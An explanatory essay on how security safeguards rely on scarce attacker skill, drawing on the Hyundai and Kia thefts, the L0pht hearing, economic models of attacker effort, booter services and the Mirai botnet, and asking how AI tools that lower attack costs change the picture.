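# Which safeguards depend on attackers lacking skill, and what AI does to them

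## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on attackers lacking skill?

People and organisations protect themselves against attack with locks, passwords, encryption, laws and the design of their machines. Some of these safeguards stop attackers regardless of what they know, but many work partly because few of the people who want to attack know how. Skill scarcity means that fewer people can carry out an attack than want to. Defenders seldom choose to rely on it, and they can rely on it for years without noticing.

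An expert can build their knowledge into a tool and share it, so that people without the skill can carry out the same attacks. Hackers were doing this with software by the 1990s, and AI may now be doing it on a larger scale. Sabin (2026) reported in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* that widely available AI tools were helping hackers breach corporate networks within hours. How much this matters depends on how many safeguards relied on attackers lacking skill.

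### The basic terms, by way of a stolen car

From 2011 to 2022, Hyundai and Kia sold millions of cars in the United States without an engine immobilizer, a device that keeps the engine from starting unless the right electronic key is present. Almost every other new car of those years had one, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), and so did the same models in Canada and Europe.

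The missing immobilizer was a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term broadly enough in its glossary to cover weak procedures as well as weak machinery, so an office that resets a password for anyone who telephones has a vulnerability too. A flaw does no harm until somebody works out how to use it. In computing, the result is an exploit, which is working code that uses a vulnerability. The car thieves' equivalent was a hotwiring trick that worked on one model after another.

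Thieves then filmed the trick, posted the videos and challenged others to copy it. This is an example of commoditization, in which a capability that needed expertise becomes a product or service that others can buy, rent or copy. The teenagers who followed the videos were like script kiddies, a derogatory name for people who attack with tools written by others and do not understand how they work. In February 2023 the two companies began offering a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability. Once patched, a car would start only if the key was in the ignition.

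Malware is software designed to cause harm, or "unwanted behaviour on computers", as the UK Department for Education's glossary for schools puts it. The best-known example is probably WannaCry, which locked people out of their computers in May 2017 and demanded payment. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, into the damage to the National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office also found that NHS bodies had received critical alerts in March and April telling them to patch their systems, but a patch protects only those who install it.

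The cars' insurance record illustrates skill scarcity clearly. Until 2020, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias ran close to the national average, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), a Highway Loss Data Institute study of US insurance data. Cars with the flaw had by then been on the road for nine years. In the second half of 2023, the claim rate was more than 11 times what it had been in the first half of 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). The old cars had not become any weaker, but many more people knew about the flaw.

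The Highway Loss Data Institute attributes the rise only partly to the videos, and the rise began during the pandemic. A general crime wave is a poor explanation, though, because the theft claim rate for cars of the same model years across all manufacturers stayed roughly level throughout.

### Skill and ability

The security writer Bruce Schneier's July 2026 essay, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, helps explain what happened to those car thieves, although it is not about cars. He distinguishes skill, which is understanding how to do something, from ability, which is being able to do it by any means. He argues that the two went together for most of history and that computers have separated them.

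Schneier's example of skill is the L0pht, a group of seven Boston-area hackers who testified before a US Senate committee in May 1998. The National Security Archive (2019) describes the session as one of the first congressional hearings to focus on cybersecurity. The hackers told the senators that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim Schneier considers partly real and partly bravado. They had spent years acquiring their skill. In the hearing transcript, the U.S. Senate's *S. Hrg. 105-609*, the member who used the name Mudge described well over a decade of independent work in cryptography, operating systems, electronics and telecommunications. Another member, aged 28, had 14 years of experience.

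Script kiddies are Schneier's contrast. They had the ability with hardly any of the understanding, and as prewritten tools spread, the number of potential attackers rose. AI, in his view, is widening the gap faster than anything before it. He does not claim that skill has become worthless, since AI systems still do better in the hands of a skilled attacker. (He also argues that long training gives doctors and engineers a moral code along with their dangerous knowledge, and that the restrictions AI companies place on their models will not hold for long.)

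Two members of the L0pht had written a program that recovered passwords from Microsoft's Windows NT operating system. One of them told the U.S. Senate committee that experts had said this would take thousands of years, but that the program did it in days or sometimes hours. Running the program took very little of the rare skill needed to find the weaknesses it relied on. The users he named were military, government and corporate security staff checking their own passwords, but such a program works equally well for an attacker.

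The number of attackers matters when a system has a weakness that nobody has tried to exploit, because the risk then depends almost entirely on how many people are trying to get in. A comment on Schneier's essay overlooks this case. It objects that the number of script kiddies makes no difference, because a defence that keeps out one of them keeps out all of them, and a defence that lets one in will let in the rest. The objection does hold for defences that keep them out. Another comment argues that the real problem is scale, because so many badly managed devices are now connected to one another. This seems true and is compatible with Schneier's point, since connection affects how many targets one attacker can reach, while the gap between skill and ability affects how many attackers there are.

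### What an attack requires

Besides skill, an attacker needs a motive, time, money, access to the target, the willingness to risk arrest, and usually some way to profit. The US government's cybersecurity glossary, CISA's *Explore Terms*, makes a similar but simpler division, listing "intent" as the companion term to "capability".

The seven members of the L0pht said they could disable the internet, but they had no wish to do harm and left it running. In the same period, the Federal Aviation Administration responded to a critical audit of its computer security by saying there was no evidence that attacks had been "anything other than common vandalism", CBS News reported. The agency was defending its own record, so its statement is weaker evidence than the L0pht's restraint.

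Attackers can sometimes substitute one requirement for another, such as money for skill. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the 2016 theft of data from the taxi company Uber, in which two criminals hired a programmer to write the tool they wanted. The tool gave them more than 100,000 working logins, but they used only Uber's and one other set before the police arrested them. Their bottleneck, the step that limits how many attacks succeed or pay, was time, and then arrest, rather than skill.

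Attackers can also lose their motive while keeping the know-how. Theft claims for Hyundais and Kias fell by 56% between the second half of 2023 and the second half of 2024, counting cars with and without the new software. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that word of the upgrade discouraged thieves from trying even the cars that had not received it. The trick was common knowledge by then, but thieves probably thought an attempt was less likely to be worth the trouble.

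### A test for dependence

Many things hold attackers back, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. To tell whether a safeguard depends on attackers lacking skill, it helps to ask whether it would still hold if everyone who wanted to attack had an expert's ability, while people's motives, money, free time and fear of prison stayed as they are now.

Safeguards fall into three kinds, according to how they work:

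- Some hold against any number of experts. A radio receiver that demands sound cryptographic proof of who is calling will reject a false instruction whether one impostor sends it or ten thousand do.
- Some work by making attack laborious. A steering-wheel lock can be cut through, as Collins (2025), in *Hyundais and Kias Are Harder To Steal Now*, concedes while recommending one, but the inconvenience may be enough to save the car.
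- Some work because few people try. The Hyundais and Kias of 2011 to 2019 were safe in this way.

Safeguards that hold against experts pass the test by definition. For safeguards that rely on the labour an attack takes, the result depends on the kind of labour. Even an expert needs time to saw through a steel bar, so a steering-wheel lock would be only slightly weaker if every attacker were an expert. When the labour is mostly expert thought, such as reading a large program to find a flaw, a tool that can do the thinking removes most of the protection.

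Safeguards that work because few people try are the hardest to judge, since people may hold back for reasons other than a lack of skill. An unlocked front door in a village passes the test, because everyone knows how to open it and its safety depends on the neighbours' goodwill and the likelihood of being seen. The cars failed the test, and the videos were nearly an experimental version of it. The case of an ordinary company is less clear. Sanabria writes that its "saving grace" has always been the ratio of criminals to potential targets. That ratio could be low because hacking is difficult, or because people fear prison and most stolen data is hard to sell. Better tools would change it much only if the difficulty of hacking is what keeps it low.

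People can also put a safeguard in the wrong group. The experts who said cracking Windows NT passwords would take thousands of years evidently thought the cryptography would hold against anybody, but Microsoft had implemented it in a way that left the passwords weak. The opposite mistake is to assume that a gap nobody has closed must be difficult to close. The 1998 hearing also dealt with an impostor who had posed by radio as an airport control tower and instructed a pilot. Mudge told the U.S. Senate committee that adding authentication would be "relatively trivial and inexpensive", and that companies left such things out because insecure products were cheaper and easier to sell.

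A patched safeguard can still depend on attackers lacking skill. IIHS noted that the Hyundai and Kia software takes effect only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and many drivers use the switch on the door instead. A group of US states alleged that thieves could easily bypass the update and had done so. Under the settlement that the California Attorney General announced in December 2025, the companies agreed to also offer a metal protector for the ignition. The update made theft harder, but experts could still defeat the cars' protection.

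### Attackers, attacks and harm

When skill stops being scarce, three quantities may change: the number of attackers, the number of attacks, and the harm. The cars show why it is unsafe to infer a rise in one from a rise in another. Vehicles with the new software had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible vehicles without it, but 50% more vandalism claims. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that thieves may have still been breaking in and then failing to drive away. If so, attacks continued while the harm from each one fell, since a broken window costs far less than a car. The claims also don't show how many thieves there were or capture the worst of the harm, which included fatal collisions.

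According to figures cited by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the WannaCry malware disrupted at least 34% of NHS trusts in England (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 or more appointments within a week. The attackers did this harm without specifically targeting the NHS. WannaCry was a mass attack, which takes hardly any more effort as the number of targets grows. A targeted attack needs separate effort for each victim, so the number of attackers and the time they have matter much more.

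The three quantities also differed in a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026. A 26-year-old man living in southern China allegedly attacked at least nine major banks and exposed the financial data of tens of thousands of people, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Experts Expect 'Security Reckoning' As AI Tools Find And Exploit Software Bugs* (2026). The harm varied widely between banks, with about 25,000 customers affected at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin and 89 at Hana, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). Investigators found traces of an AI hacking tool.

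These accounts don't establish how skilled the attacker was without the tool, so we can't tell from this case whether AI made up for a lack of skill. The Straits Times headline *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026) implies that AI is enabling attacks by people who could not have carried them out before. The headline on a commentary by Kaplan (2026), the head of a security company, in *NSA official turned founder*, is instead about AI multiplying the expertise that attackers already have. If the man was a novice, AI increased the number of people able to break into a bank, but if he was already an expert, it increased the number of attacks and may have left the number of capable attackers unchanged.

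## Why have most poorly defended people and computers been left alone?

Most internet users ignore most of the security advice they receive, and most of them come to little harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why. It cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet by the estimates it quotes, criminals took over the accounts of fewer than 5% of users each year.

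Most poorly defended people and computers have been left alone because there are far too few attackers for everyone to have one. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that two billion internet users would outnumber even two million criminals by 1,000 to one, and that two million would be about a third of the number of software developers in the world. The common saying in computer security that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link fits a victim whom a determined attacker has singled out. Taken literally, it would wrongly imply that everyone with a bad password will eventually lose their account.

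Attackers may be few partly because skill is scarce, but Florêncio and Herley's explanation doesn't depend on that. Even expert criminals would leave most people alone as long as attacking them cost more than it brought in.

### Attacks that work once and lose money at scale

A criminal who attacks the public at large doesn't know in advance who has been careless. The successful attempts have to pay for all the failed ones, so the attack must be profitable on average over everyone it reaches. In slightly simplified notation, Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected profit as:

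profit = (1 − s) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − K

Here pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker would gain from that person, and Σ adds up pᵢGᵢ for everyone attacked. The chance that a bank or another company stops the fraud is s, and K is the cost of the whole campaign.

Florêncio and Herley's main example is a person who has $100 in a bank account and uses their dog's name as the password. The money is easy to steal only for somebody who already knows about the dog and the habit. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of users choose their dog's name, that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. Together, these rates give one success for every million people tried, so a campaign against a million people would bring in about $100. Other criminals can think of the same trick. If 100 of them try it, they all get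 into the same account and take an average of $1 each, which is far less than it costs to try to find out a million dogs' names.

The percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the three conditions are unrelated, but people who post about their dogs might be more likely to use a dog's name as a password. Even if the answer were off by a factor of 100, the attack would still not be attractive.

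Careless people escape in this example because others are careless in different ways. One person uses the dog's name, another a football team and a third a birthday, so an attack on any one habit fails against nearly everyone. This variety does not protect a person from someone who has singled them out, such as a former partner who remembers the dog and needs only one guess.

It can also disappear when the costs change. Florêncio and Herley applied the same reasoning to reused passwords. They supposed that a thief had stolen 1,000 Facebook passwords, that 1% of the owners used the same password at their bank, and that the thief could work out the bank username for 1% of those. The thief would then have only a one-in-ten chance of opening a single bank account. But *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI language models may change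 cybercrime, lists "credential stuffing", in which criminals try leaked usernames and passwords on other sites, among the familiar mass attacks. Password reuse did become worth exploiting, at least where the leaked username works on other sites and software can automate the attempts.

### The cost of attention to one victim

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) asks how targeted attackers, who can't automate their work, can compete with mass attackers, whose costs rise little as the number of victims grows. In a talk on the paper, reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), he said that with a mass attack "you attack everyone as often as possible".

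To compare the two, he took a spam campaign that other researchers had documented, in which the spammers sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If they only broke even, the campaign cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who spends an hour on each victim can reach 386 people, if his time is valued at the US minimum wage. The spammers reached about 900,000 times as many.

Personal attention makes an attack more convincing. Herley cites an experiment on phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get passwords or other information. Generic messages fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%. This 4.5-fold improvement does little to offset reaching 900,000 times fewer people. Herley calculates that personalising the spam would have been profitable only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email.

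A targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth much more than average. According to the abstract of *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this requires value to be concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. An attacker can't easily single out a rich person who looks like everyone else.

The cost of labour can determine whether people are worth attacking. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attempt on one person has a 1% chance of gaining $2,000 and otherwise gains nothing, so it is worth $20 on average. If the attempt takes $50 of labour, the attacker loses $30 on average and will leave such people alone. If the labour costs $5, and the victims' money and defences are unchanged, the attacker makes $15 on average and should try as many of them as possible.

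Part of the labour is finding victims, which Herley argues is harder than it seems. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attempt in 20 must succeed, the attacker needs an outward sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that mammograms come back positive about 14.5 times as often for women with breast cancer as for women without it. Medical researchers have had decades of data, whereas a criminal has to find many profitable victims before learning what they have in common. Even after a successful break-in, the attacker still has to turn access into money, which takes more work.

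Scarce skill makes attacks more expensive. An hour of a capable hacker's time costs more than the minimum wage because few people can do the work. But much of the labour is not especially skilled. Reading a stranger's social media posts and writing them a plausible email takes patience more than expertise, and the need for this labour protects people even from criminals who are very good at hacking.

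### The attacker who avoids work

The same reasoning applies to flaws in software. An attacker who knows of thousands of vulnerabilities still has to develop or buy a working exploit for one before earning anything from it. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) mathematically models the decision to develop a new exploit. In the model, an attacker keeps using an existing exploit and develops another only when the old one no longer earns enough.

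The earnings from an exploit decline because the owners of vulnerable machines gradually protect them. The model describes the decline as:

N_V(t) = N·θ·e^(−λt)

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of vulnerabilities for which the attacker has exploits.
- N_V(t) is the number of machines that the attacker can still reach through those vulnerabilities at time t.
- N is the total number of target machines.
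- θ (theta) is the share of those machines that have the vulnerabilities in V.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which owners install patches or otherwise block the attack.
- t is the time since the attacker began.
- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718, and e^(−λt) is the share of vulnerable machines that remain unprotected at time t.

If λ is 2 per year, about 37% of the vulnerable machines are still open to attack after six months, 14% after a year and 2% after two years.

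The model also includes C, the attacker's fixed cost of developing a new exploit, which is the same whether the exploit reaches ten machines or ten million. Allodi and colleagues describe exploit development as slow work that needs a lot of expertise, so C is where skill scarcity matters in their model. They treat the cost of keeping an exploit running as negligible by comparison.

Before paying C, the attacker considers how many more machines the new exploit would open. A second exploit for the same version of a program opens hardly any, because the first already works on every machine running that version. The attacker also values money less the later it arrives, at a discount rate δ (delta).

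A simplified case with invented figures shows how the parts fit together. There are a million machines, and a new exploit would reach 5% of them, or 50,000, that the attacker could not reach before. Owners patch at a rate of 2 per year, the discount rate is 0.5 per year, each machine earns the attacker $1 for every year it stays open, and upkeep is free. Write r for the $1. At the start, the machines earn money at a rate of $50,000 a year, but patching and discounting together shrink this at a rate of 2.5 per year. The exploit's lifetime value is then:

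r·N·θ / (λ + δ) = $50,000 / 2.5 = $20,000

An attacker who can develop the exploit for $5,000 makes a $15,000 profit and goes ahead. If development costs $50,000, the attacker would lose $30,000 and leaves the flaw alone. All 50,000 machines are equally vulnerable in both cases, but in the second, their owners might conclude from years without an attack that their security was adequate.

In the full model, an attacker also gains little by hurrying to replace an exploit that still earns well, and may wait a long time before developing a new one, even if it would be profitable.

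### What the attack records showed

Allodi and colleagues tested three main predictions of the model on about two million attack signatures, the traces that Symantec's security software recorded when it detected an attack. The records covered more than a million machines, some for up to three years. The researchers compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first.

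The first prediction was that mass attackers would use only one exploit for each version of a program. If so, the second attack in a pair should usually use the same flaw as the first, sometimes a flaw in a different version of the program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version. In all four categories of software, the second attack most often used the same flaw. For browser plug-ins, the other two kinds of second attack also followed the predicted order. For office-type software, there were none of either kind to compare, and for servers the difference between the two was too small to be sure of.

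The prediction failed for Internet Explorer, the only browser in the data, where attacks on a second flaw in the same version were more common than attacks on a different version. The researchers traced this to one pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, for which the second exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the first. Without that pair, the order was as predicted. They found this explanation only after seeing the result, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been. But it does suggest that attackers use a second exploit when C is close to zero, as they did here when getting one took almost no extra work.

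The second prediction was that attackers would prefer flaws that are easy to exploit. Nobody outside the criminal world can observe C directly, so the researchers used a standard rating of how complex each flaw is to attack. Easy flaws were associated with fewer attacked machines per pair of attacks. The model predicts this seemingly contrary result because a cheap exploit can pay for itself on fewer machines. The test is rather indirect, and the statistical model explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked.

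The data best supported the third prediction, that attackers would be slow to adopt new exploits. The model implied a wait of more than 100 days, and in the data it took about 800 days before a further attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

Attackers' reluctance to develop exploits would also help explain why so few flaws account for most attacks. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier work in which web attackers used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites a higher estimate, that attackers exploit about 15% of published flaws, so the share depends heavily on how researchers count. Even so, Allodi reports that, across most types of software, the most attacked 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of the attacks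 on a million internet users.

Much the same is true of zero-days, flaws that attackers know about before the software's maker has had a chance to fix them. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) describes a worldwide search of attack records that found fewer than 20. Two were used in a combined two million attacks, and the rest in hardly any. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Kenna that only 6% of exploited flaws ever affected more than one organisation in 100.

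The evidence for the work-averse attacker comes only from the customers of one security company and was collected in July 2013, long before AI could help anyone write an exploit. It also covers only mass attackers. A group targeting a particular bank will look for whatever flaw that bank has, and Allodi doubts that it makes sense to assign probabilities to such attacks.

A rival explanation is that attackers reuse old exploits because only a handful of people may have the skill to write them, and those few can't produce new ones any faster. Allodi and colleagues think this unlikely, since several sellers compete in the underground markets for exploits, but they accept that they can't rule it out with their data. The two explanations have similar implications for AI. A tool that writes exploits would lower C if attackers are avoiding work, and would make up for the shortage of experts if too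 few people have the skill.

### What changes when attacks become cheaper

Herley calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort". If cost fell to zero, his model and the work-averse model would both reduce to the weakest-link model, in which attackers may use any flaw against anybody. Attacks will always cost something, but the models also indicate which ones become profitable first as costs fall.

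When C falls, attackers can profit from exploiting software with fewer users. In the worked case above, an exploit that costs $50,000 has to open more than 125,000 machines to make a profit. At $5,000 it needs more than 12,500, and at $500 more than 1,250. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI could make neglected programs worth attacking in this way. They reason that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have concentrated on popular software even though it is better defended. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that attackers could use a neglected program to get into more important systems.

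Attackers would also have less reason to stop at one exploit per program. Allodi and colleagues suggested that defenders might often do better to block the one attack in circulation than to install every patch. That advice is reasonable while a second exploit takes a lot of work to develop, but it could become dangerous if attackers can produce another whenever the first stops working.

Cheaper labour per target also makes poorer victims worth attacking. In the earlier example, an attempt that cost $50 needed a 2.5% chance of gaining $2,000 to break even. If the attempt costs $5, a 0.25% chance of gaining $2,000 is enough, as is a 1% chance of gaining $500. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to let criminals tailor attacks to very large numbers of people, which until now has taken too much human effort. Evidence on recent fraud is needed to tell whether this is already happening to ordinary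 people.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged language models to be worse than human experts at finding flaws, and they expected the effect to show first in obscure software. The models have since improved a great deal. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, note that Mozilla credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview model with identifying 271 bugs fixed in a single version of Firefox, a well-known and actively maintained browser.

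Even so, Pesoli and colleagues warn against assuming that attackers' abilities will grow in proportion to the number of bugs found. Finding a bug is only part of C, because the attacker must still turn it into a reliable exploit. Attackers can also get in without exploiting a vulnerability. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, intruders first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by misusing passwords or other credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. A criminal who can already buy a working password cheaply has less use for a cheap exploit. Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and fix flaws, although somebody still has to check and release the fixes. Faster patching would help, but in the worked case, doubling the patching rate only reduces the exploit's value from $20,000 to about $11,000, so an attacker who can develop it for $5,000 would still go ahead.

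Competition between attackers also reduces what each can earn. Florêncio and Herley divide the takings among rivals in the dog's-name example, but the worked case for the work-averse attacker assumes that a machine earns $1 a year however many criminals are after it. If exploits became cheap for everyone, more attackers would chase the same victims and stolen goods would lose value, as Herley believes had already happened to stolen passwords and hijacked computers. This would limit how many attackers could make a living, but it would help victims less, because they lose the same money however many thieves share it.

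All these models mainly describe people who attack for profit. Allodi and colleagues allow for attackers who are rewarded with reputation on hacker forums, but Florêncio and Herley exclude revenge, curiosity and the desire for fame, along with well-resourced groups that pursue a chosen target for a long time. A vindictive former employee doesn't need an attack to make money, so poor returns would not have deterred them. Fear of being caught, or not knowing how to carry out an attack, may have held them back.

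## What happened when anyone could download or rent an attack tool?

Many people who have used ready-made attack tools wanted to win a game or settle a quarrel rather than make money. Their use of these tools is therefore fairly direct evidence of how many attacks a lack of skill had been preventing.

### From hackers to customers

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of how cybercriminals take up new technology, describes the 1980s and early 1990s as a period when a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools and carried out a few very disruptive attacks. The web then brought in many script kiddies, some of whom were in effect apprentices and later became skilled.

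The best-known of them was a 15-year-old from the Montreal area who called himself Mafiaboy. In February 2000 he used other people's tools to knock Yahoo, eBay, Amazon and CNN offline with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with so much traffic that legitimate users can't get through. The consultancy Yankee Group soon put the cost at about $1.2 billion, a figure news reports have often repeated. But most of that was a fall in the companies' market value on the days of the attacks, rather than lost sales or repair bills, so it is poor evidence of what the disruption cost. The case is still good evidence that a teenager with little skill could disrupt some of the largest sites on the web.

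Hughes and colleagues describe how a market for tools became a market for services. The early tools were hard to use, so customers needed help with them. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for access, which meant customers no longer had to operate them.

### The booter business

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks. According to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), a month's subscription typically cost $10 to $20 and bought attacks strong enough to cut off a home connection or a website without specialist protection. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of police action against booters, found that prices started at a few dollars a month. A typical attack lasted five to ten minutes, and some services let customers order one by typing a command in a chat channel.

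The customers were often gamers who wanted to force an opponent offline, and some were teenagers disrupting online exams at school. The victims were mostly home users, who made up 71% of victims in France, 89% in the United States and Germany, and 98% in Britain, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues.

After police seized a large group of booters, they redirected the seized addresses to a page run by Vu and colleagues, who could then observe customers' visits. Only about 2% of visits came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. The researchers take this as a sign that most customers had little technical skill. It could also mean that customers saw no reason to hide, since many of them wrongly believed that using a booter was legal.

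Some of these businesses were large. A leaked database from the booter vDOS listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks, and its operators reportedly earned over $600,000 in two years. Customers reportedly used another booter, Titanium Stresser, for 1.7 million attacks, and a British court sentenced its 19-year-old operator to two years' detention. But most booters earned very little. Vu and colleagues note that many operators had started as customers.

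### What happened when police closed booters

If customers can't attack without a booter, closing booters should reduce the number of attacks. Collier and colleagues tested this with records from decoy machines that attackers tried to use in one common type of flooding attack. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, it is:

ln(expected attacks) = a + b × week + season + c × event

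Here ln is the natural logarithm, a sets the starting level, b is the growth trend, and "season" adjusts for the time of year, since attacks rise in the school holidays. "Event" is 1 in the weeks when a police action may have had an effect and 0 in other weeks, so c measures the effect. For an FBI operation in December 2018, c was −0.393. Since e^(−0.393) is about 0.68, there were about 32% fewer attacks than expected from the trend and season.

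Collier and colleagues found five significant falls, each of which they matched to an event:

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking site HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai malware, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
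| The FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

The researchers looked for falls in the data and then for events that could explain them. They had about a dozen publicised events to choose from, so some of the matches could be coincidences. They are doubtful about the court cases, because the effects varied widely between countries and other things were disrupting the market when the Mirai sentence was reported. The evidence that the takedowns reduced attacks is stronger. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) used traffic data from internet providers and an internet exchange to study the same FBI operation. It also found a fall in attack traffic, but only a temporary one, and one booter was soon back under a new address.

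Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized the sites of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized 11 sites, nine of them for the second time. Vu and colleagues measured the effect with four separate datasets of attack records. The first round reduced attacks by 20–40% for about six weeks at most, and the second had no clear effect. The estimate for the first round may be too high, because two of the four datasets also show a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown.

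Of the 48 booters in the first round, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Traffic to the new sites was down by 80–90%, but the number of attacks recovered. Customers may have moved to new booters or to other kinds of attack. The two largest booters, which by their own figures accounted for more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds.

These results suggest that some customers could not or would not attack without a working booter, at least for a while. The falls in attacks probably understate how many, since they don't capture customers who quickly found another booter. Vu and colleagues argue that the police would have succeeded if only skilled people could carry out such attacks. So far, no takedown has achieved that for more than a few months.

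A much cheaper measure targeted motive instead. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, even though British customers could still rent the same booters, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in attacks on British targets resumed within months of the campaign's end. Collier and colleagues infer that the warnings mainly put off newcomers, which would mean that newcomers had been driving the growth.

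### What followed the publication of Mirai

Mirai is malware that took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had their factory-set passwords. It combined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together. On 21 September 2016, its creators' botnet hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest attacks on record. The traffic peaked at 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average for the 269 attacks on the site since 2012, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017).

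Nine days later, one of Mirai's authors posted its source code on HackForums, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had identified 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. They can't say that each group had a different operator, but some operators were clearly rivals, since Mirai attacks targeted about a tenth of the control servers' addresses. The researchers counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims in five months.

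Three weeks after the code appeared, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company whose service helps browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and other popular sites became unreachable for many people. The attacker was probably trying to disrupt only gaming services. The Dyn addresses under attack were linked to Sony's PlayStation network, and the same botnet was attacking other gaming services that day.

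The botnet that hit Dyn was probably the largest of the 33, but the researchers found no sign that its operator had developed the malware over time. Another operator kept changing their version, and their botnet ranked only 19th in size. Copying the code seems to have been enough to cause one of the most disruptive attacks of the period.

Other operators did add to the code. One gave it a new way to infect home routers, and in November 2016 this variant caused an outage for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a retrospective by the security company Censys. Another botnet attacked the Liberian telecom company Lonestar Cell hundreds of times, though reports disagreed about whether this damaged internet access across the country. Dozens of variants followed over the next few years, and *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*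 concludes that publishing the code was a significant cause.

The police caught the three authors, who were 21 and 22 when a US court sentenced them in 2018. They had helped investigators, and the court gave them five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and an order to pay $127,000. A court later ordered one of them to pay another $8.6 million for attacks on Rutgers University. Police also arrested a suspect in the Deutsche Telekom case in February 2017.

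### Insecure devices or easy tools?

The commenter on Schneier's essay who blamed scale rather than skill was thinking of botnets like these. The commenter saw the problem as hijacked machines being able to form huge botnets at all, no matter who builds them. Antonakakis and colleagues largely agree, attributing Mirai's rise mainly to the devices' lack of basic security.

The attack on Krebs came before the code was public, which supports them. Booter attacks also depended on insecure machines. Collier and colleagues traced most of the growth in 2017 and 2018 to attacks that misused a single type of server. Faster connections are a less convincing explanation, at least for Mirai. Most infected devices searched for new victims at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, which suggests weak hardware or slow connections. The estimate is probably too low, but Mirai's strength seems to have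 come from the number of devices rather than their individual speed.

Insecure devices are only part of the explanation, though. They were just as insecure in the week before the code was published, when far fewer people could use them this way. Attacks also levelled off in Britain while the warnings ran, even though the same vulnerable servers remained available. The supply of insecure machines mainly limits how powerful an attack can be, rather than how many people can launch one.

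### How much attackers, attacks and harm increased

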